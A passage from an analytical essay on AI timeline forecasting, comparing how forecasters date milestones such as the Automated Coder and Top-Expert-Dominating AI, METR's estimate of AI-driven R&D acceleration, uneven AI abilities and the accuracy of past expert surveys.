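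A chart by the forecasting firm FutureSearch shows that the same forecasters moved their dates for the superhuman coder later during 2025, towards the firm's more conservative view. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier again in early 2026. FutureSearch uses the superhuman coder as a proxy for AGI, which amounts to converting between the two milestones by treating them as arriving at the same time. The AI Futures Project's own version of AGI, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, comes later than the superhuman coder.

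Kokotajlo and Lifland have also used a method in which the interval does change with the date. Their group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, imagined AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. By February 2026 they judged that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that, if that continued, this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The estimate stretches the interval as well as delaying its start, since a year divided by 0.65 is about a year and a half. Keeping the scenario's original interval would put superintelligence in late 2028, around six months earlier than they estimated. They also expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would lengthen the interval further unless automation made up for it.

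### August: new indicators and a slower takeoff

By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in the time horizon as a starting point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards as capability grows, and the forecast date depends enormously on the answer. The forecasters added two indicators, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers.

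They prefer the speed-up. Their simplest version assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at a steady rate. If the speed-up is $u_0$ today and an Automated Coder corresponds to $u_{AC}$, and the gain doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder. These give a wait of 21 months and a date of May 2028. Here is how the answer changes with other values, keeping the doubling time at 5 months:

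| Speed-up in August 2026 | Speed-up at Automated Coder | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 32 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 44 |

The full model's median for the Automated Coder is a speed-up of 32, and using it instead of 20 moves the forecast only four months later. The method's main attraction is that a forecaster can be quite wrong about the required speed-up without changing the date much. Errors about the current speed-up matter more. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in April, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and the resulting dates are more than two and a half years apart.

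The revenue method converts an economic measure to a capability milestone. Revenue at the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They point out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, both weak indicators of what its AI can do.

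All three indicators gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which reassured them a little. These were their overall forecasts:

| Forecaster | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

None of the three indicators measures the wait after the Automated Coder, but the August update changed that wait too. The earlier model had let the leading company benefit from better algorithms without first spending time training a new system on them. Lifland and colleagues corrected this by simulating the company's training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The correction lengthened the wait, even though their dates for the Automated Coder itself moved slightly earlier. Any interval copied from the April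 version therefore leaves out this training time.

Other changes had the opposite effect. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, partly because of a then-unpublished evaluation. He also shortened the model's takeoff by hand because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making computer hardware. Halstead accounted for the same omission by giving each simulated takeoff a maximum length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. A run in which Top-Expert-Dominating AI came twenty years after the Automated Coder could thus be shortened to two years. With 25% probability, he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for research steps that the model might have missed.

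These adjustments are reasonable, but they mean that anyone who reuses the interval from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI also relies on the forecaster's views about chip factories and overlooked delays.

### November: METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration

The largest revision followed METR's investigation at Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the investigation between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since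 October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, exaggerating the later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), so it may not carry over to messier work.

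In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted evidence to avoid helping other developers.

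From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. (Eighty per cent of a 90% increase is 72%, which is about the same.) Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. In August, the group had thought that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By the new estimate, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

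All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo gave that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's change is larger, because his August median for the Automated Coder, a much easier milestone, was January 2030. Even with the correct interval between the two milestones, a forecast starting from that date would have put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2030 or later.

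To date the Superhuman AI Researcher they used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
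| Use a small model by Tom Davidson, assuming better software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives the earliest date. In the runs that pass the filter, AI usually has better research taste than the simple trend suggests, typically matching a median researcher's by September 2026, and automation keeps adding to the speed. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most runs that reach 1.7 by November.

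Filtering has an advantage over moving the first date and adding an old interval. Each surviving run has its own date for every milestone, so filtering revises the waits between milestones as well as the dates. But the surviving runs are a small, unusual subset from a model that had just failed badly. If they reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons, their later intervals could also be wrong.

Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of the most likely faults, in their view, concerns coding as AI approaches the Automated Coder. If the fault is confined to that stage, the predicted waits after the Superhuman AI Researcher might need little change. If AI's research taste is also improving faster than they had assumed, those waits should shrink.

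Their forecasts for the next milestone vary more, from a 35% to a 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. Suppose that it can't arrive without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that "likely" in 2027 means a chance above 50%. Someone at 35% must then think that, if the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives before 2028, there is a 35% to 70% chance that the later milestone does too. For someone at 65%, the range is 65% to 100%. So forecasters who agree about the first milestone may still disagree a lot about whether the second takes months or years.

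### Whether evidence about research applies to later milestones

Most of the methods in the November table don't date any milestone beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher. To date later milestones, a forecaster needs a view about what automated researchers could achieve, and METR's finding is less directly relevant to that.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two questions separately. He thinks the finding is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the feedback into three links:

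1. Better AI supplies more research labour. Recent models have added far more labour than he expected, so he now thinks this link is much stronger.
2. More labour gets more research done. He takes the doubled pace as a sign that a shortage of computing power has not yet held researchers back, which counts against the view that it always would. A shortage could still appear later.
3. More research produces better AI. If some of the recent acceleration came from progress simply being easier than before, this link is also a little stronger than he thought.

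On this reasoning, the evidence should lead forecasters to expect automated research sooner and a shorter wait between it and superintelligence. A forecaster who moves the date for automated research two years earlier but keeps the old interval will move the date for superintelligence by only two years, when it should move by more.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, came to doubt that the evidence supports so large a revision. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but didn't rule out computing power for experiments. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. A model by Greenblatt suggests that doubling this computing power from its usual level would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times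 as fast. If Anthropic gave its researchers extra computing power, Davidson's second inference would also be weaker, because their faster progress wouldn't show how much progress they could have made without it.

The speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report are another weak point. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. Taken literally, that is close to Cotra's research parity, which in April she didn't expect until about 2030. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of its older GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3, far below seven. This probably understates the total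 effect of AI, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

None of this evidence concerns the step from Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is the more important objection for converting forecasts. The AI Futures Model treats that step as more AI research. People who expect a long wait usually think that AI will first need data from other fields, and METR didn't investigate whether they are right. Someone who held this view in August could accept that AI research will be automated two years sooner without changing their date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would make the interval two years longer. Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out, because his three links are all about AI improving AI.

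Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the step to be quick because a company can use automated researchers to build better AI. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so a forecaster can be less confident than the AI Futures Project about the first date and still agree with it about the interval.

Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for AI that can fully automate AI research, Tadepalli uses it for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the AI Futures Project reserves it for AI well beyond the top experts. A headline about "superintelligence in 2027" could refer to any of the three, and a reader who applies the date from one definition to another assumes that both milestones arrive at the same time.

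### One person's date with another person's interval

Before the November evidence, three forecasters had published enough to compare the intervals between some of their medians. Halfway through August, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was less than two and a half years away, which puts it in early 2029 at the latest. Redwood Research gives Greenblatt's figures from early 2026 and, for comparison, Cotra's:

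| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, November 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, around the end of 2028 | Just over a year |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, November 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, by early 2029 | About 16 months at most |
| Cotra | Research parity, early 2030 | Production parity, mid-2032 | About 2.5 years |
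| Greenblatt | Research parity, early 2031 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, mid to late 2034 | About 3.5 years |
| Greenblatt | Research parity, early 2031 | Production and conflict parity, late 2034 | Almost 4 years |

Cotra and Greenblatt date research parity about a year apart. Adding Greenblatt's interval between research parity and production parity to Cotra's research parity date would put production parity in late 2033 or early 2034, at least a year later than she forecasts. Adding Cotra's interval to Greenblatt's date would put production parity in the second half of 2033, more than a year before he expects it. Greenblatt's later milestone also covers winning wars, and the dates don't show how much of the difference this accounts for.

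The errors are larger for the AI Futures Project's milestones. Greenblatt has said that his forecasts are close to Lifland's but earlier for the Automated Coder and later for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Lifland's April median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, so Greenblatt's gap between the two milestones must be about four years or more. Applying Kokotajlo's gap to Greenblatt's Automated Coder forecast would put Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2031 or earlier, roughly three years before Greenblatt expects it. Applying Greenblatt's gap to Kokotajlo's Automated Coder forecast would put it in late 2031 or later, nearly three years after Kokotajlo expects it.

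Although Lifland and Greenblatt agree closely, applying Lifland's interval to Greenblatt's forecast would get the order of their dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI wrong. Greenblatt expects the Automated Coder earlier than Lifland does, so adding Lifland's interval to his date would imply that he also expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI earlier, when he actually expects it later.

Greenblatt's reasons help explain his long interval. He thinks AI is advancing very quickly on software tasks that it can easily check, because it can keep testing its work and fixing its mistakes. In many other areas its judgement is still poor and, he believes, is improving much more slowly than its general ability to act on its own. If so, AI could take over coding early and still need years to match top experts in fields where it can't easily tell whether it has done well. His forecasts also allow for ordinary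 regulatory obstacles, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August have assumed the fastest technically feasible progress. Some of the extra time in his interval may therefore be for delays that Kokotajlo and Lifland have deliberately left out.

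## Uneven abilities and the order in which milestones were reached

Greenblatt's long interval depends on AI improving faster at work it can check than at work it can't. If AI's abilities are that uneven, it may reach milestones in an unexpected order, and someone converting a forecast could add years when they should subtract them. AI has now reached enough milestones to compare the actual order with the order forecasters predicted.

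### Jagged profiles

AI models keep getting better but still fail in confusing ways, as Helen Toner points out in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk. In 2024 the best models could answer about half the questions in GPQA, a PhD-level test designed so that searching the web doesn't help. The same models struggled to determine whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop, Claude chose the stock and set the prices, but hesitated over an offer of $100 for drinks worth $15 and sold metal cubes at a loss.

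Toner gives four reasons why this jaggedness might last:

- AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, because training can then reward success. Nobody can quickly score a business strategy.
- Some work fits into text that a model can read. A codebase does, but knowing which university administrator to ring about a grant mostly doesn't.
- In some settings, hackers or military opponents are trying to make the AI fail.
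- Physical work is harder for AI than cognitive work, and many desk jobs include some of it. An event planner, for example, may need to walk around the venue.

Mathematics suits AI on all four counts, while house wiring is physical and depends on what the electrician finds behind the wall. Toner doesn't rule out that automated AI research will remove these weaknesses, and she accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. But she thinks forecasters give too little attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

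*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, and gives GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories. The two models came out about 29 months apart, so the total would reach 100% in early 2029 if it kept rising at the same pace. However, GPT-4 also scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the trend in that domain doesn't support the 2029 date.

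### One factor behind most benchmark scores

There is also good evidence that AI abilities rise together. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on many tests vary together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for a set of frontier models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in people.

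The results depend somewhat on the tests and models chosen. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A later analysis found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation, and a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

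A strong general factor helps with some conversions, because a model's scores on a few benchmarks then predict its scores on others. But the model's abilities can still be very uneven. Suppose three models score 10%, 50% and 90% on a mathematics test and 1%, 2% and 3% on a test of office chores. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variation, yet the best model is excellent at mathematics and very poor at chores. A forecaster could convert one score into the other within this range, but the scores don't show when a model will reach 90% on chores.

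Newer models also tend to be better at everything, partly because companies use more computing power and train for many skills at once. Two abilities with separate causes would therefore still improve together as long as companies kept working on both. Even benchmark scores don't always rise together, though. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge, although few models may have had scores on both.

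The choice of benchmarks matters most for milestones outside computing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the close agreement between benchmarks as a weakness, because the agreement suggests that many of them measure the same thing. None of these analyses shows that the general factor extends to physical tasks such as laundry or plumbing.

### What benchmarks leave out

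OpenAI designed its GDPval benchmark to be closer to real work, with tasks that hundreds of experts helped build from jobs across the American economy. GPT-5.2 matched the human experts soon after GDPval's release, but AI's effects on the economy remained small. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that any benchmark has this problem, because tasks that a computer can run and score quickly are tidier than most work. Benchmarks also often stop being useful within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

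In February 2026 the essay's author, who works at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three pieces of their own work instead, and forecast when AI would do each one well enough to use:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to correct | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
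| Copy a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The order in which the author expected AI to learn these tasks differs from how hard they are for people. Building the website would take a person several days, and publishing the article takes about two hours of tedious copying, yet the author expected AI to learn to build the website first. The author also found writing the article easier than building the website, but expected AI to take at least a year longer to learn to write it.

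Uneven abilities make it hard to use METR's time horizon as a general scale of progress, because METR measures mostly software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, models could complete tasks of about an hour half the time. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

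Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which means operating programs by looking at the screen, but Epoch AI reports that they were growing at about the same rate. That would make a conversion possible. If software horizons are $r$ times as long as screen-work horizons, and both double every $d$ months, then screen work reaches any given length

$$D = d \log_2 r$$

months after software does. With $r$ between 40 and 100, screen work is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At two doublings a year, the rate in the essay, the interval is about 2.7 to 3.3 years. At METR's newer rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it is only 1.6 to 2 years. So even two abilities that stay in the same order and grow at the same rate don't have a fixed interval in years.

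If the ratio still holds, a software horizon of 27 hours corresponds to 16 to 40 minutes of screen work. The two-hour publishing job would then still be beyond most agents, though by less than three doublings. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from older models and METR has since changed its tasks.

### The order forecast in 2016 and 2023

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers about dozens of separate tasks as well as HLMI. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year. The table gives the number of years until a 50% chance of feasibility in each survey, with a judgement of where each task stands in December 2026:

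| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Done by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 8.2 | Under 10 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | Under 10 | Probably not |
| Assemble any LEGO set with a general-purpose robot | 8.4 | Under 10 | Probably not |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | Under 10 | Yes |
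| Wire a new house | Not asked | 17 | Probably not |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 43.4 | 22 | Yes, with a caveat |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | Not asked | 27 | Yes |

The judgements about physical tasks rest partly on the debate between Cotra and Lee, neither of whom thinks humanoid robots are very useful yet. Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations, but the survey also requires them to be as fast as a typical shop employee. The theorem milestone has a caveat because it requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, whereas people have mostly supplied the problems.

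An inversion is a pair of tasks that AI achieved in the opposite order to the forecast. Four of the tasks in the table are done and three probably aren't, so there are twelve pairs of one done and one undone task. Eight of them are inversions of the 2023 forecasts. Respondents correctly expected Python before all three physical tasks, and the Putnam competition before house wiring. But they also expected laundry and LEGO before the Putnam, and all three physical tasks before publishable theorems and long-standing problems. Counting theorems as not yet done would reduce the inversions to six out of twelve.

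Those seven tasks include the most striking cases, so they show that large inversions happen but not how common they are. Patrick Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 tasks from the first survey. Levermore judged that AI had done ten of them by February 2023, and the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if AI had done the task, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31.

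So the order the researchers predicted was informative, at least for the first few years. The evidence isn't strong, since Levermore shuffled the dates only once and some judgements were subjective. Changing two of those judgements soon afterwards worsened the original score to 0.21. AI was also already ahead of the forecasts in coding and writing, and behind them in robotics and games. The test came too early to catch the largest errors. The survey had put the Putnam and publishable theorems decades away, so the fact that AI had achieved neither by 2023 still counted in the researchers' favour.

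Milestones within a single field can also be reached out of the forecast order. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to beat the best people at new levels of the game *Angry Birds* in three years, and to beat professional testers at all Atari games in about nine. *Atari early* judged that the Atari milestone was probably already feasible, while AI had still not reached the *Angry Birds* milestone after its forecast date.

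Respondents don't seem to have linked their forecasts for narrow tasks to their forecasts for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, while HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Comparing the later surveys with 2016, Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 task forecasts had moved later, though HLMI had moved earlier. Part of this may be an artefact, because they kept asking about tasks that AI may already have done, and respondents who didn't know that would give future dates. Still, anyone who had estimated HLMI by adding a fixed interval to the dates for narrow tasks would have moved it in the wrong direction.

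### Mathematics arrives early

In 2025 the LEAP panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved by then. Tetlock and Karger report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of reaching this milestone by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it 30% or less by 2040.

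AI Impacts asked about something harder, a solution without further human input, and got later dates. Respondents to its 2023 survey gave a 50% chance by about 2050. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts for LEAP, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median answer in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI used a method from unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. The dispute could affect whether the solution meets AI Impacts' condition about human input, but not whether it meets LEAP's condition, which counted substantial assistance from AI. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other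 open problems.

When a single event given a 10% chance happens, that doesn't show the forecast was bad, since one in ten such events should happen. But AI Impacts' respondents were off by 24 years in 2023 and by about 28 years in 2024. Their forecast date had moved later less than two years before AI solved the problem.

The 2023 respondents also expected HLMI in 2047, about three years before AI solved a problem of this kind. Those forecasts were consistent, because machines could outdo human workers at every task without solving a problem that has defeated the best mathematicians. In fact AI solved such a problem first, at a time when machines probably couldn't wire a house. Using the forecast gap to convert the actual date of the solution, September 2026, to a date for HLMI means subtracting about three years. That puts HLMI in 2023, which is clearly wrong.

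In mathematics, forecasts of the order of milestones proved more accurate than forecasts of the time between them. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants about ten years before it could produce publishable theorems. AI won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in 2025, and little more than a year later it was solving hundreds of open research problems. Todd also overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

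The forecasts seem to have been so wrong because people in 2016 ranked tasks roughly by how hard they are for humans, putting laundry early and research mathematics near the end. Toner's causes would have suggested a different order, since a computer can check a proof, while laundry requires handling physical objects. Toner gave the talk eleven months before the Navier–Stokes solution, but could already see that mathematics was advancing quickly. A forecaster could use those causes to predict some inversions, but they give no obvious way to estimate how many years will separate two tasks.

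### Which forecasts AI has beaten

Todd compared a range of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
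| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on national output and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | None so far |

Nearly all the errors were in the same direction, as one would expect if a common cause were driving progress. Todd thinks a big reason for them was uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. A forecaster who underestimates that trend will expect progress in coding, mathematics and revenue to come later than it does.

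But the errors differ greatly in size. FrontierMath scores were more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast, while the use of AI at work was apparently ahead by much less. LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours by 2030. If most forecasters expected steady growth from 4% at the end of 2025 to 18% five years later, 5.7% is only a little over a year ahead of schedule. This comparison is rough, because the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Moving every forecast three years earlier because of FrontierMath would have overcorrected the forecast for AI use at work.

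AI's lack of large effects on employment so far is only weak evidence about how much time would pass between the mathematics milestone and mass unemployment, because a productivity J-curve could hide a change that was a few years away.

Forecasters who agree about benchmarks may still disagree about later milestones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. One explanation is that the two groups have similar views about benchmarks but different views about how much a high score means. Epoch AI says Lifland and Erdil differ in this way. If so, a reader can't infer either group's date for HLMI from its forecast for a coding benchmark, because the groups expect different intervals between a given score and HLMI.

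### Averages, thresholds and "every task"

Inversions among narrow tasks don't necessarily make broad milestones unpredictable. A broad milestone covers many tasks, so one that comes early may offset another that comes late. How well this works depends on how many failures the definition allows. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master ten tasks, one each year from 2027 to 2036 (an invented example). The table shows when it would master half, nine tenths and all of them, and what happens if the forecaster is badly wrong about one task:

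| Case | Half | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2031 | 2035 | 2036 |
| The last task arrives in 2026 instead of 2036 | 2030 | 2034 | 2035 |
| One task slips from 2030 to 2060 | 2032 | 2036 | 2060 |

The milestones for half and nine tenths of the tasks stay four years apart in every case, even when one task is ten years early or thirty years late, so they would be easy to convert into one another. The interval between nine tenths and all ten grows from one year to 24 when one task is thirty years late, because a milestone that requires every task has to wait for the slowest. An early task has much less effect. When one task arrives ten years early, the last milestone comes only one year sooner.

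This steadiness depends on the errors being mostly independent. If two of the ten tasks need a robot with good hands, and such robots don't arrive until 2060, the nine-tenths milestone also slips to 2060. A general speedup in AI research would move many tasks earlier at once. Averaging therefore protects a forecast against surprises about particular tasks, but not against errors about a cause that many tasks share.

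In *On Jaggedness* (2026), Coey observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this seems to go with how optimistic they are about its abilities. Milestone definitions differ in the same way. HLMI depends on AI's worst performance, while transformative AI could come from a few areas where AI performs best. As AI's abilities become more uneven, these two milestones could be reached further apart in time.

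Other definitions fall in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI may fail at up to 10% of the tasks in an occupation, but it has to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, so it can't arrive until AI succeeds in the last of them. The practical test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires the ability to automate only 95% of remote jobs, so a few jobs that AI still couldn't do wouldn't delay it. For example, if AI took an extra decade to manage university grants as well as the best administrators, the institute's AGI could arrive ten years later without any delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

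## Forecasting each target separately or one given another

A labour ministry can ask forecasters about employment directly, without knowing whether AI will learn to manage university grants before or after it can do most remote jobs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to predict American labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. The median forecast was 61% at the start of 2030 and 58.3% at the start of 2050.

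A ministry that trusts these economists doesn't need a date for AGI or an estimate of how long AGI would take to affect jobs, because they have already allowed for AI, ageing and whatever else they thought relevant. But if AI advances much faster than they expected, the ministry can't tell from the 58.3% alone how far to lower that figure. It needs a conditional forecast that assumes rapid progress in AI.

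### What makes a good target

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has worked on AI Impacts' surveys, thinks a good target should track something people care about and be easy to forecast. Ideally, it should also be simple or concrete and depend only on the AI, not on the rest of the world. Familiar milestones do badly by these standards. AGI has no agreed definition, and Stein-Perlman cares about how capable a system is, not how general. HLMI is more clearly defined but will probably arrive after the events forecasters should be watching for.

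Whether AI is transformative depends on the world as well as the AI, so the date it arrives can be ambiguous even when nobody disputes the facts. Stein-Perlman imagines that the AI of 2025 would take ten years to cause a change as large as the industrial revolution if progress stopped there, while the AI of 2026 would take one year. The 2026 systems would cause the transition because they would get there first, but the 2025 systems were already capable of causing it, so one could argue for either year.

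These criteria can also conflict. The ministry cares about employment, which depends on many things besides AI. A coding benchmark score depends almost entirely on the AI and is easy to check, but the ministry doesn't want to know it for its own sake. It is therefore reasonable to forecast several targets, especially since different methods suit different targets. Stein-Perlman points out that comparisons with the human brain are most informative about humanlike abilities, while models of economic growth are informative about the economy. Using one method for both targets would require converting a forecast of one into a forecast of the other.

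The Forecasting Research Institute asks its LEAP panel many specific questions. According to *Introducing LEAP*, over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer monthly questions that are detailed enough for the institute to check the answers later. In late 2025 the topics included the total capacity of the world's largest data centres and the year when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion.

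Experts also forecast the best score on the hard problems in the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, and their median forecast was 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The panel therefore learned quickly that its forecast was about five years too late. An equally large error in a forecast of AGI in 2050 might go unnoticed for much longer.

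However, one reader of those results pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, just two more than the previous top four models between them. The score was precise and easy to check but weak evidence of a big improvement in AI's abilities.

A precise definition can also leave out events that seem to belong. In spring 2026 the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A company that wanted to know whether governments might cut off its customers'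 access would probably have counted it.

### Explicit and hidden links

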